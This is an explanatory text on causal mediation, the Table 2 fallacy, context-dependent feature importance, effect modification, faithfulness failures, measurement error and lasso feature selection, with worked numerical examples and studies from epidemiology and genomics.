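Some epidemiologists object to the natural effects themselves. The natural direct effect contains Y(1, M(0)), the outcome for a person who receives the treatment but whose mediator has the value it would have had without treatment. A randomised experiment can estimate the average outcome with treatment from one group and without treatment from another, even though nobody can be observed in both conditions at the same time. But neither group can be used to observe Y(1, M(0)), because once a person has received the treatment, it is too late to find out what M would have been without it.

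To fill this gap, Pearl's formulas rely on the assumption that, among people with the same background variables, M(0) is independent of Y(1, m). Researchers call this a cross-world assumption because the two quantities belong to incompatible situations. Miles notes that the assumption cannot be falsified.

Naimi and colleagues also doubt that natural effects are useful for policy. Women who take hormone replacement therapy see doctors more often and have more mammograms, so doctors detect more of their breast cancers. A health service can decide which women to screen, but it cannot give each untreated woman exactly the screening she would have had on hormone therapy. Naimi and colleagues therefore recommend controlled direct effects, which describe interventions that someone could carry out.

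Pearl's defence is that some practical decisions switch off a path without fixing a variable. For example, if a drug's headache side effect were removed, patients would no longer take aspirin for those headaches but would still take it for headaches with other causes. Naimi and colleagues reply that explaining how to switch off the path requires adding another variable on it, and the effect then becomes a controlled direct effect in a more detailed graph. Their argument is a good reason to specify the intervention when the aim is to choose a policy, but it is less persuasive when the aim is to explain how an effect came about, since an explanation need not correspond to a policy.

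Randomised interventional effects avoid the cross-world assumption. Instead of giving each person his or her own M(0), they use a value G(0) drawn at random from the M(0) values of people with the same background variables. G(1) is the corresponding draw from the M(1) values. The effects are

interventional direct effect = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]
interventional indirect effect = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))].

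An experimenter could assign these values if they knew the two distributions and could set M. The effects can also be estimated when X affects a common cause of M and Y, as long as that cause is measured.

Interventional effects have the disadvantage that they may not describe mediation. Miles shows that the interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even if no individual has an indirect effect. Suppose that in half the population, X raises M from 0 to 1, but M does not affect Y. In the other half, M is always 0 unless someone intervenes, and raising it to 1 would raise Y by 1. X has no direct effect on anyone. Changing X therefore changes nobody's Y, because X affects M only in people whose Y does not respond to M. But if the dataset does not record who belongs to which half, G(1) is 1 for a random half of everyone. Half of the people whose Y responds to M then receive M = 1, which raises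 the average of Y by 1/4. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 1/4, although the total effect is zero.

*Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) proposes another set of effects meant to avoid both problems. The difficulty largely disappears in neural networks, because researchers can run the same network on two inputs and copy internal values from one run into the other. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) notes that this procedure computes natural indirect effects exactly.

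### The Table 2 fallacy

The second table in a medical paper often lists the coefficient of every variable in a regression. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warn that readers tend to interpret all these coefficients as the same kind of effect. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Age affects smoking, both affect the risk of infection, and all three affect the risk of stroke. The regression includes age and smoking to remove confounding.

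In a regression of stroke on HIV, smoking and age, the coefficient for HIV estimates its total effect, because no variable in the model lies between HIV and stroke. The coefficient for smoking estimates only a direct effect, because the regression holds HIV fixed and so excludes the strokes that smoking causes through HIV infection. The coefficient for age excludes any effect that age has through smoking or HIV.

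A linear version with invented numbers shows how misleading the table can be. Treat the variables as continuous quantities, and let every arrow have a strength of 1:

Smoking = Age + e₁
HIV = Age + Smoking + e₂
Stroke = Age + Smoking + HIV + e₃.

The noise terms are independent of age and of one another. The regression gives age, smoking and HIV a coefficient of 1 each. Raising age by one also raises smoking by 1 and HIV by 2, so stroke risk rises by 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The equal coefficients therefore wrongly suggest that the three variables matter equally.

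Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured variable U that affects smoking and stroke. In the linear version, U is added to both equations, is independent of age and the noise terms, and has the same variance as e₁. The best estimate of U from the measured variables is half the difference between smoking and age, so the coefficient for smoking rises by 1/2 and the coefficient for age falls by 1/2.

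| Variable | Direct effect | Total effect | Coefficient without U | Coefficient with U hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoking | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Age | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

When U is unmeasured, the coefficients for smoking and age measure neither a direct nor a total effect. Age and stroke have no common cause, but adjusting for smoking still biases the age coefficient because smoking is a collider of age and U. The HIV coefficient is still correct because adjusting for smoking and age blocks every path from HIV to stroke through U. A regression designed to estimate one variable's effect can therefore do so correctly even when its other coefficients are biased.

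One remedy is to fit a separate model for each total effect. In the linear example, a regression on age alone gives the correct total of 4 whether or not U exists. For smoking, the analyst should include age and leave out HIV. This regression gives the correct total of 2 if U does not exist, but 2.5 if U exists and is hidden, because omitting a mediator does not remove confounding. Westreich and Greenland also suggest reporting only the coefficient for the main exposure, or stating which kind of effect each coefficient estimates.

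Interactions create a further difficulty. In a regression with the product X·M, the coefficient of X is its direct effect when M is zero, so it depends on where the scale for M begins. The earlier equation Y = X + M + X·M gives X a coefficient of 1. If the analyst records M′ = M − 1 instead, the same equation becomes

Y = 1 + 2X + M′ + X·M′,

and the coefficient of X is 2.

Anyone who interprets a predictive model also risks committing the fallacy. *Reflection on modern methods*, which compares models for prediction with models for intervention, advises that estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model. Features selected for predictive accuracy may be unsuitable for estimating the effect of any exposure, because they can include effects of the target, such as X₃ in the four-feature system.

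## When does a feature matter only in a certain context?

In Kohavi and John's example with five features, the target Y is 1 exactly when X₁ and X₂ differ, a rule called exclusive-or. If X₁ and X₂ are two fair coin flips, knowing only one of them doesn't change the odds of Y, but knowing both determines it.

X₁ always affects Y, but the direction of the effect depends on X₂. Turning the first coin from tails to heads raises Y from 0 to 1 if the second coin shows tails and lowers it from 1 to 0 if the second coin shows heads, so the average effect is zero.

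Few rules for combining two features make them informative together but uninformative alone. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) mistakenly gives the product of two fair 0/1 features as an example. X₁ is informative alone in that case, because the product is 1 half the time when X₁ is 1 and never when X₁ is 0. The example works if the features take the values −1 and 1 instead. The product is then 1 when they match and −1 when they differ, which is exclusive-or with different labels.

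### Why selection methods can miss such features

If the class is whether two fair coins match, a filter that scores each feature separately gives both coins a score of zero. Guyon and Elisseeff illustrate the same problem with noisy measurements that form four clusters at the corners of a square, where diagonally opposite corners belong to the same class. The two classes overlap completely along either axis alone, but a nonlinear classifier that uses both axes separates them easily.

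Decision trees can represent exclusive-or, but the usual way of training them often fails to find it. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and each result leads to a branch with its own next test. Training is usually greedy: at each branching point, or node, the algorithm picks the feature that gives the largest immediate improvement in prediction. Until the tree has split on one of the coins, neither coin looks more useful than an irrelevant feature.

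Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, prove that greedy trees need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features to learn such a target. The same is true of random forests, which average many trees. The best possible tree would need a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but searching all trees takes too much computation. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) describes a compromise algorithm that looks more than one split ahead. Looking two splits ahead is enough to recover exclusive-or.

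Greedy methods do better when the features that form the context are informative by themselves. Tan and colleagues give the example

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₁·X₂·X₃,

where each feature is −1 or 1. X₃ has no correlation with Y overall, but a greedy tree splits on X₁ and X₂ first, and within each of the resulting branches X₃ is correlated with Y.

### Defining context-dependence

Turney's *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* (1996) divides features into three kinds. A primary feature is informative about the target by itself, a contextual feature is informative only in combination with others, and an irrelevant feature is never informative. For a program that recognises spoken vowels, the sound spectrum is primary, the speaker's accent is contextual and the speaker's hair colour is irrelevant.

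This classification is separate from Kohavi and John's distinction between strong and weak relevance, which depends on whether a feature is still informative once all the others are known. A contextual feature can be strongly relevant, as both coins are. Suppressors that are unrelated to the target, such as allergy in the lung-cancer data, are contextual too.

Turney illustrates the definitions with a table of probabilities for a 0/1 target. From it one can calculate how likely Y = 1 is for each combination of a primary feature X₁ and a contextual feature X₂:

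| | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 1 | X₂ unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| X₁ = 1 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| X₁ unknown | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Knowing X₂ alone doesn't change the odds of Y, but it reverses the best guess from X₁. If we know only that X₁ is 1, the best guess is that Y is 0, but if we also know that X₂ is 1, the best guess is that Y is 1. Turney calls X₁ strongly context-sensitive to X₂ in such a case. The term requires one primary and one contextual feature, so it does not apply to exclusive-or, where both features are contextual.

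Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2016), in *Context-dependent feature analysis with random forests*, base their definition on mutual information. The mutual information I(Y; X) is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. Let C be the context variable, which may be one of the features or something external, such as the hospital that supplied the data. A feature X is context-dependent if there is some set B of other features, with values b, and some context c for which

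I(Y; X | B = b, C = c) ≠ I(Y; X | B = b).

Learning the context changes how much X reveals about the target for at least one set B of other known features, which can be empty. In exclusive-or with X₂ as the context, X₁ provides 0 bits about the target when the context is unknown and 1 bit in either context. The definition compares each context with the case where the context is unknown, because comparing the two contexts with each other would show no difference here.

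(Social scientists also use "contextual effect" for something else, the influence of a group on its members, such as that of a neighbourhood on the people who live there.)

### Changes that cancel

Sutera and colleagues call a context-dependent feature context-complementary if knowing the context never reduces the information the feature provides, whatever other features are known, and context-redundant if knowing the context never increases that information. The coin X₁ is context-complementary. An exact copy of the context variable is context-redundant, because it provides no further information once the context is known.

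Knowing the context can make a feature more informative for some examples and less informative for others. In an example by Sutera and colleagues, X₁, X₂ and the context C are independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. If X₂ equals C, then Y equals X₁. Otherwise Y is 2 or 3 at random. When C is unknown, X₁ provides 0.5 bits about Y, whatever the value of X₂. When C is known to be 0, X₁ provides 1 bit among examples with X₂ = 0 and none among examples with X₂ = 1, so the average is still 0.5 bits.

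The most obvious test for context-dependence is to calculate one importance score from the whole dataset and another from each context, then compare them. The test misses the dependence here because X₁ would score 0.5 every time. It can also produce false positives. If the analyst trains a separate forest for each context, the forests will evaluate different combinations of features, so their scores can differ even when the context is irrelevant.

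### A score for context-dependence

Sutera and colleagues therefore calculate the change separately at each node of a single forest:

1. Grow many trees on the whole dataset, without using the context variable. At each node, choose the feature to split on at random.
2. At every node t that splits on X, calculate the information that X provides about Y among the examples that reach the node.
3. Repeat the calculation using only those examples at the node that have C = c.
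4. Take the size of the difference, ignoring its sign, and multiply it by p(t), the share of all examples that reach the node.
5. Add up the results within each tree and average over the trees.

As a formula, the score of X for context c is the average over trees of

Σₜ p(t) · |I(Y; X | t) − I(Y; X | t, C = c)|.

The features that a tree has already split on serve as the set B. In the example where the changes cancel, half of the trees split on X₁ first and show no change. The other half split on X₂ first, and then there is a change of 0.5 bits in both branches. The score is therefore 0.25, whereas the simple comparison gives zero.

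With unlimited data and trees, a feature is context-independent exactly when its score is zero for every context. Leaving out the absolute value in step 4 shows the direction of the change. If the size of the sum stays the same, all the changes had the same sign, and the feature is either context-complementary or context-redundant. With limited data, chance alone makes the scores positive. Sutera and colleagues therefore shuffle the context labels 1,000 times and use the proportion of shuffles that produce a higher score than the real data as the p-value.

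### An example with a switch

Their first test uses four fair coins, C, X₁, X₂ and X₃. If X₁ is 0, the target is 2. If X₁ is 1, the target equals X₂ in context 0 and X₃ in context 1. The context thus acts as a switch between X₂ and X₃. Sutera and colleagues calculated the scores exactly from the formulas instead of estimating them from data:

| Feature | Importance in whole dataset | Importance in context 0 | Importance in context 1 | Context score, context 0 | Context score, context 1 |
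|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X₂ | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| X₃ | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

An ordinary importance ranking would place X₂ and X₃ far below X₁ and wouldn't show that each of them is useless half of the time. Their importance in the whole dataset is even lower than 0.25, their average importance across the two contexts. Someone who doesn't know the context can't tell whether the target depends on X₂ or X₃, so each feature predicts the target less reliably.

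X₁ is context-independent with respect to C, but it is also a switch, because X₂ and X₃ have no influence when X₁ is 0. If the analyst chose X₁ as the context, X₂ and X₃ would again be found to be context-dependent. The result always depends on which context variable the analyst chooses, and the method requires that this variable was recorded. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) deals with the harder case in which the context variable was not recorded.

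### Features that change because others do

The second test uses digital displays that form each digit from seven segments. The features record which segments are lit, and the target is the digit. Sutera and colleagues made two copies of the data, one for each context. In context 1, they made segments X₅, X₆ and X₇ irrelevant to the digit. They also added a feature X₈ that was irrelevant in both contexts.

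As expected, X₅, X₆ and X₇ were context-dependent and X₈ was not. But the four unaltered segments were also context-dependent. For example, the importance of X₁ was 0.41 in context 0 and 0.62 in context 1, although its relation to the digit was the same in both. X₁ matters more when three of the segments are useless because the other segments then duplicate less of its information about the digit.

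The totals confirm this. In context 0, the feature importances add up to 3.32 bits, the amount needed to identify one of ten equally likely digits. In context 1, the four remaining segments together provide 2.72 bits, more than the 2.07 bits credited to them in context 0.

A high context score can therefore mean either that a feature's own relation to the target has changed or that other features have become more or less useful. Comparing how informative the feature alone is about the target in each context helps distinguish these cases. X₁ alone is equally informative in each context.

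### Tumours in two medical datasets

Sutera and colleagues also applied the method to 132 patients whose cancer had spread. The target was the location of the original tumour, out of 22 possibilities, and the context was the patient's sex. Four features had p-values below 0.05:

| Feature | Importance, women | Importance, men |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue type of the tumour | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Neck | 0.08 | 0.23 |
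| Peritoneum (lining of the abdomen) | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Abdominal | 0.29 | 0.15 |

With 16 features and two contexts, one or two of the 32 tests should give p-values below 0.05 by chance. For three of the four features, however, none of the 1,000 shuffled datasets scored higher than the real one. These differences are probably real in this dataset, but they don't necessarily reflect a difference in how cancer spreads. Ovarian cancer occurs only in women and prostate cancer only in men, so a predictor has to distinguish between different sets of locations in the two sexes. Sutera and colleagues note that the biological relevance of the findings still needs to be verified.

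Sutera and colleagues' last dataset contains 113 tissue samples from patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. The context was the subtype of the cancer, mesenchymal in 56 samples and proneural in 57. They took 32 genes from one signalling pathway and predicted the activity of each from the other 31, to find which links between genes depended on the subtype. They found 49 context-dependent links for the mesenchymal subtype and 26 for the proneural subtype with the new score, but only 3 and 4 with the simple difference between global and per-context importance.

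Sutera and colleagues attribute the gap to the new score's greater sensitivity, but the numbers are weak evidence of real links. With 32 × 31 = 992 ordered pairs of genes and a threshold of 0.05, about 50 pairs would pass by chance for each subtype even if no link depended on the subtype. The paper mentions no correction for this. The tests are not independent, so the number of chance findings could be well above or below 50. No experiment tested whether any of the links exist.

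The guarantee that the score detects every context-dependent feature doesn't cover this dataset either. It assumes unlimited data and features with separate categories, whereas gene activity is continuous. Trees that split at random also have trouble when there are many features. Tan and colleagues point out that the depth of a balanced tree grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. Halving 113 samples at each node leaves a single sample after about seven splits, so each path can use only a few of the 31 genes.

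### Information and causal effects

The information a feature provides about the target can change between contexts while its causal effect stays the same. In the display data, the digit determines which segments light up, so no segment affects the digit in either context. Even when a feature is a cause, the information it provides depends on how much it varies. Suppose Y always equals X, and X is 1 for half of the patients in one hospital and for 90 per cent in another. X provides 1 bit of information about Y in the first hospital and only 0.47 bits in the second, but raising X from 0 to 1 raises Y by 1 in both.

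A feature's effect can also change with context while the information it provides stays the same. Let X and C be fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let Y = X if C is 0 and Y = 3 − X if C is 1. X provides 1 bit about Y in each context and when the context is unknown, so it is context-independent by the definition above. But changing X from 0 to 1 raises Y by 1 in context 0 and lowers it by 1 in context 1.

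Mutual information does not detect this reversal because it treats the values of Y as labels. For numerical targets, Sutera and colleagues replace it with the reduction in the variance of Y. X reduces the variance by nothing when the context is unknown and by 0.25 in each context, so X is context-dependent. They note that changing the measure changes which features count as context-dependent.

Epidemiologists speak of effect modification when the size of a causal effect differs between groups. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, distinguishes this from interaction between two interventions. A researcher studying effect modification might ask whether attending weekly religious services has a different effect on people born in Australia than on people born in Egypt. Here the researcher considers intervening on attendance but not on birthplace.

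A treatment's effect can differ between groups even if the variable that defines the groups doesn't cause the difference. Bulbulia describes an education programme whose effect depends on whether people experienced deprivation in childhood. Childhood deprivation also affects how well people do at school, so the programme's effect will differ between people with high and low educational achievement, even if achievement makes no difference to how the programme works. The grouping variable should not be a result of the treatment, because comparing people within a group could then remove part of the treatment's effect, as happens when a regression holds a mediator fixed.

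### Effect modification depends on the scale

Whether an effect differs between groups can depend on how one measures it. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, use data on lung cancer among people with and without exposure to asbestos:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Risk for non-smokers | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Risk for smokers | 0.95% | 4.50% |
| Difference | 0.84 points | 3.83 points |
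| Ratio | 8.6 | 6.7 |

Smoking adds more to the risk of people exposed to asbestos than to the risk of people who aren't, but it multiplies their risk by a smaller factor. Whether asbestos strengthens the effect of smoking therefore depends on whether the effect is measured on an additive or a multiplicative scale.

If two factors both affect an outcome, they always interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. For example, if smoking adds the same number of percentage points to two different starting risks, it multiplies them by different factors. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that merely reporting an interaction on some scale is uninteresting, because it only means that both factors have an effect.

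Differences are more useful than ratios for deciding whom to treat. In a hypothetical example, a drug raises the cure rate from 2 to 5 per cent in patients with one genotype and from 4 to 9 per cent in patients with another. The ratio is higher for the first genotype (2.5 against 2.25), but treating 100 patients with each genotype would cure three more patients with the first and five more with the second. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (Kowall, Stang and Rathmann, 2025) reports that guidelines for reporting medical studies recommend giving both absolute and relative effects.

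The same problem arises in interpreting predictive models. Many classifiers add up the features' contributions to the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then convert the sum into a probability p. Suppose the log-odds are −4 + 2A + 2B, where A and B are each 0 or 1. Changing A from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the log-odds whatever the value of B, but it raises the predicted probability by 10 percentage points when B is 0 and by 38 when B is 1. A is therefore context-dependent if one regards the probability as the model's output, but not if one regards the log-odds as the output.

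### Context-dependence created by a collider

A feature can become informative in a context even though it never affects the target. Martin and Haufe, who are concerned with how such features distort importance scores, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both carbohydrates and diabetes raise blood glucose, so glucose is a collider:

breakfast → glucose ← diabetes.

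In their equations, the size of the breakfast is independent of whether the patient has diabetes. But a larger breakfast makes a high glucose reading weaker evidence of diabetes, just as an allergy makes a cough weaker evidence of lung cancer. With their numbers, a patient with a glucose reading of 125 has a 47 per cent probability of diabetes after a carbohydrate intake of 40, but only 3 per cent after an intake of 60.

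With glucose as the context, breakfast is context-dependent in the same way as the coin X₁ in exclusive-or, because each provides information about its target only once the context is known. But turning over the coin changes the target, whereas eating a larger breakfast doesn't change whether the patient has diabetes.

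## Why can data alone not tell these relations apart?

Data recorded without any intervention do contain some information about causes. Suppose X affects Y only through a mediator M:

M = X + e₁
Y = M + e₂,

where X and the noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. As in any chain, X and Y are independent once M is known, so the best predictor of Y from both features gives M a weight of 1 and X a weight of 0. If X also had a direct effect of 0.5, its weight would be 0.5. An analyst who knows the order of the variables, has measured M exactly and has missed no common cause can therefore read the direct effect of X from its weight.

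Cheng and colleagues give conditions under which this works even if nobody knows how the features affect one another. The data must be faithful to the causal graph, the dataset must include every variable in the graph and no effects of the target, and the model must return the exact probabilities. The model's output then responds to a feature if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the target. They state this for the average response, which can be zero for a context-dependent feature, as in exclusive-or, so checking individual cases is safer. Any of these conditions can fail without the data showing it.

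### Equivalent graphs

Different causal graphs can produce exactly the same data. Let X, M and Y be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. In the chain X → M → Y, let M = aX + noise and Y = bM + noise. The correlations are then r(X,M) = a, r(M,Y) = b and

r(X,Y) = r(X,M) · r(M,Y) = ab.

In the fork X ← M → Y, let X = aM + noise and Y = bM + noise. All three correlations are the same as in the chain, and they determine the whole distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish the two graphs. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, X and Y have a correlation of 0.4 in both. But intervening to raise X by one raises Y by 0.4 in the chain and doesn't change Y in the fork. The reversed chain X ← M ← Y, in which the target causes both features, also fits the data.

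Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, showed how to recognise equivalent graphs from the graphs alone. Their rule, as summarised in *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023), is that equivalent graphs link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them.

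Colliders are therefore the main source of information about direction. In the artificial lung-cancer data, smoking and the risk gene are independent in the whole population but associated among people with cancer. No chain or fork produces this pattern, so an analyst could infer that both arrows point towards cancer. The earlier four-feature system, X₁ → X₂ → Y → X₃ ← X₄, contains a single collider, X₃. With unlimited data, an analyst who assumed faithfulness and no hidden variables could infer that Y affects X₃, but three graphs would remain for the other features:

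- X₁ → X₂ → Y
- X₁ ← X₂ → Y
- X₁ ← X₂ ← Y

X₂ could be a cause or an effect of the target, and X₁ could be an indirect cause of the target, share a cause with it, or be an indirect effect of it. The best predictor is the same in all three cases.

### Hidden common causes

The problem becomes worse when the dataset omits a common cause. Let X = U + e₁, where nobody has measured U, and consider three possible equations for Y:

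| Equation for Y | Effect of raising X by one |
|---|---|
| Y = U + e₂ | 0 |
| Y = 0.5X + e₃ | 0.5 |
| Y = X − U + e₂ | 1 |

U, e₁ and e₂ are independent and normal with variance 1, and e₃ is independent of them with variance 1.5. In all three systems, X and Y have variance 2 and covariance 1, so the data on X and Y are the same. A regression therefore gives X a weight of 0.5 each time, but this is the true effect only in the second system.

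Cheng and colleagues call a feature a proxy if a hidden direct cause of the target also affects the feature, as U affects X in the first equation. They accept proxies as substitutes for the hidden causes when explaining a model. That may be reasonable for judging whether a model relies on sensible information, but not for choosing an intervention, since changing the proxy does not change the target.

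A feature that affects a proxy can also receive a weight, because it acts as a suppressor. Cheng and colleagues point out that a simple check of whether the feature by itself is associated with the target exposes it. The check fails if the variable in the middle also acts on the target. For example, let

M = X + U + e₁
Y = M + U + e₂.

X acts on Y only through M. But M − X contains information about the hidden variable U, so the best predictor of Y is 1.5M − 0.5X. The weight on X wrongly suggests a direct effect of −0.5. X is associated with Y whether or not the analyst holds M fixed. Cheng and colleagues found that such false positives were rare in their experiments on partly artificial data. How common they are in other data depends on unmeasured variables.

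### Effects that cancel

Direct and indirect effects can also hide each other. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, study systems like

M = 0.5X + e₁
Y = 0.8M − 0.4X + e₂.

The indirect effect of X is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the direct effect is −0.4, so the total effect is zero. If the variables are normally distributed, then X and Y are independent, so a filter would discard X even though X affects Y along two paths.

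X and Y become associated once M is held fixed, as they would if M were a collider. A method that assumes faithfulness would therefore infer the graph X → M ← Y. It would miss the direct and indirect effects of X on Y and reverse the arrow from M to Y.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would have probability zero if the strengths of the arrows were drawn at random from a continuous range. But *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) argues that methods with reliable error rates in finite samples need the stronger assumption that no dependence is too close to zero.

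Uhler and colleagues tested how often that stronger assumption holds. They generated 10,000 random graphs for each setting, with arrow strengths drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. In graphs with 10 variables and an average of two neighbours per variable, about 90 per cent contained at least one real dependence with a correlation below 0.01, and about 70 per cent contained one below 0.001. For a correlation of 0.01 to be twice its standard error, an analyst would need roughly 40,000 examples.

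Some of these near-zeros came from weak arrows rather than cancellation, so Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulation with a minimum arrow strength. This helped greatly in graphs with only one path between any two variables, where nothing can cancel, but made hardly any difference in graphs with many alternative paths. The problem disappears if the analyst knows the causal order of the variables, because estimating each arrow separately is then enough.

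Blood proteins may provide a real example. *CRP and SAA1 Haplotypes Are Associated with Both C-Reactive Protein and Serum Amyloid A Levels* (2016) examines variants of a gene that affects the level of serum amyloid A (SAA), which correlates with the level of C-reactive protein (CRP). The variants' estimated total effects on CRP were close to zero (−0.006 to 0.054), and none was statistically significant. The estimated direct effects and the estimated effects through SAA were similar in size but opposite in sign.

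The study interprets this as one effect suppressing another, but the reported estimates also fit a hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Both proteins rise during inflammation, and a hidden common cause produces the same pattern even when the gene has no effect on CRP, as in the earlier system with M = X + U and Y = U.

### A mediator measured with error

Return to the chain M = X + e₁, Y = M + e₂, and suppose that the dataset contains only a noisy measurement of the mediator,

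W = M + e₃,

where e₃ also has variance 1. X and W are now two equally noisy sources of information about M. The best estimate of M is their average, so the best predictor of Y is

0.5·X + 0.5·W.

X has a weight of 0.5 although its direct effect is 0. If e₃ has variance v instead of 1, the weight on X is v/(1 + v). Even a fairly precise measurement with v = 0.1 leaves X with a weight of 0.09, and more data only increase the certainty that this weight is not zero. *Orienting the causal relationship between imprecisely measured traits using GWAS summary data* (2017) derives that in genetic studies, too, some association remains unless the mediator is measured without error.

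Gastonguay, Keele and Churchill (2023), in *The trouble with triples*, measured how often measurement error in the mediator misleads a statistical method that chooses between causal graphs. In a chain from X through a mediator to Y, the correlation between X and Y equals the product of their correlations with the mediator. If both of these are 0.8, for example, the correlation between X and Y is 0.64. Now suppose the measured mediator has a correlation of 0.9 with the true one. The correlations of X and Y with the mediator fall to 0.72, and their product falls to 0.52. X and Y still have a correlation of 0.64, and the excess looks like a direct effect of X on Y.

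Gastonguay and colleagues simulated 100,000 chains with varying amounts of measurement error. With 200 examples per dataset, the method chose the correct graph 41 per cent of the time and wrongly added a direct effect 39 per cent of the time. With 5,000 examples, it wrongly added a direct effect in up to 88 per cent of datasets, and it identified only a quarter of the chains correctly even when the measured mediator correlated at 0.95 with the true one.

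They then applied the method to mice. A gene's DNA is copied into RNA, which the cell uses to make a protein, so a DNA variant that affects both the RNA and the protein will usually affect the protein through the RNA. When the method could choose only between three graphs without partial mediation, it identified this chain from DNA to RNA to protein in 32 per cent of 2,023 cases in one group of mice and in 10 per cent of 967 cases in another. Some variants may affect a protein by another route, but probably not most of them.

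The group with the lower success rate had the more precise protein measurements. Because the RNA measurements were noisy, a precise protein measurement could predict the true RNA level better than the RNA measurement itself. The method then often inferred that the protein affected the RNA. Measuring one variable more precisely can therefore make the inferred causal graph less accurate.

### Several equally predictive feature sets

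Even without measurement error, a cause and a non-cause can carry the same information about the target. Suppose A is 0, 1 or 2, and the probability of disease T depends only on whether A is 2. Let B be 2 whenever A is 2, and otherwise 0 or 1 at random. Neither A nor B determines the other, but either is enough to tell whether A is 2. If T also has an effect C, the sets {A, C} and {B, C} therefore predict T equally well. Comparing their accuracy can't show that A causes the disease and B doesn't, even with unlimited data.

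The example simplifies one by Statnikov and Aliferis in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*. They wanted to explain why studies of the same disease often select different genes that predict it about equally well. Each of the two sets in the example is a Markov blanket, also called a Markov boundary. *A Recursive Markov Boundary-Based Approach to Causal Structure Learning* (2020) notes that a target has only one Markov boundary under faithfulness. Finding several therefore means that faithfulness has failed.

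Statnikov and Aliferis designed an algorithm to find all such sets. It selects one set, removes some of its genes from the dataset and selects again. If the new set predicts as well as the original, the algorithm keeps it and then tries other removals. In artificial data with 72 known optimal sets, it found all 72, whether the data had 30 variables or 1,000.

Small samples explain only part of the disagreement between studies, although many researchers had blamed them for it. Statnikov and Aliferis tested this explanation by generating datasets of 300 to 30,000 samples that closely imitated real gene activity. The number of equally predictive sets fell at first as the sample size increased, but from 4,500 samples onwards it stayed between 160 and 644. Over that same range, the number of sets that did not contain another selected set stayed between 53 and 279.

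They also used six pairs of real cancer datasets, selecting genes in one dataset and testing the predictions in another from a different laboratory or measuring platform. The algorithm's sets matched the best average accuracy in five of the six pairs. In the sixth, they fell short by less than 0.009 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So a set of genes can predict well in new patients and still be only one of many that would do so. Statnikov and Aliferis suggest that this could be due to hidden variables, shared measurement noise or data processing that makes genes more alike, as well as real biological redundancy.

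A feature can appear in most of the sets without being a cause of the disease. In the example with A, B and C, C appears in both sets although it is an effect of the disease, and the only cause appears in just one.

### Correlated features and small samples

The lasso can select a feature that does not act on the target even when the target has a single Markov boundary. Let X₁, X₂ and the noise terms be independent with variance 1, and let

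Y = X₁ + X₂ + e
X₃ = (2/3)·X₁ + (2/3)·X₂ + (1/3)·e₃.

X₃ adds nothing to a prediction from X₁ and X₂, but the lasso can use it to reduce the penalty on its weights. Replacing weights of 2w/3 on both X₁ and X₂ with a weight of w on X₃ reduces the penalty from 4λw/3 to λw and adds only w²/9 to the average squared error. A small enough w therefore always lowers the sum of error and penalty, so X₃ has a positive weight at every λ for which the lasso selects anything. For λ between 2/3 and 8/3, the lasso selects only X₃ and omits both causes.

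The usual guarantee that the lasso will find the right features doesn't cover such cases. It requires the irrepresentable condition, which says that when one predicts any irrelevant feature from the relevant ones, the absolute values of the weights must add up to less than 1. In the example, they add up to 4/3. An analyst can't check the condition without already knowing which features are relevant.

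With limited data, chance also affects which of several correlated features the lasso selects. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, demonstrated this by randomly dividing 51,808 homes from an American housing survey into ten groups of about 5,000. In each group, they used the lasso to predict the logarithm of a home's value from 150 variables. They kept λ the same in every group, so differences in penalty strength could not explain differences in selection.

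The lasso left more than half of the variables unused in every group, but the variables it selected changed from group to group, with few stable patterns. Its accuracy stayed roughly constant. Variables such as the number of rooms and the floor area are close substitutes, so which of them the lasso keeps depends on small random differences between samples.

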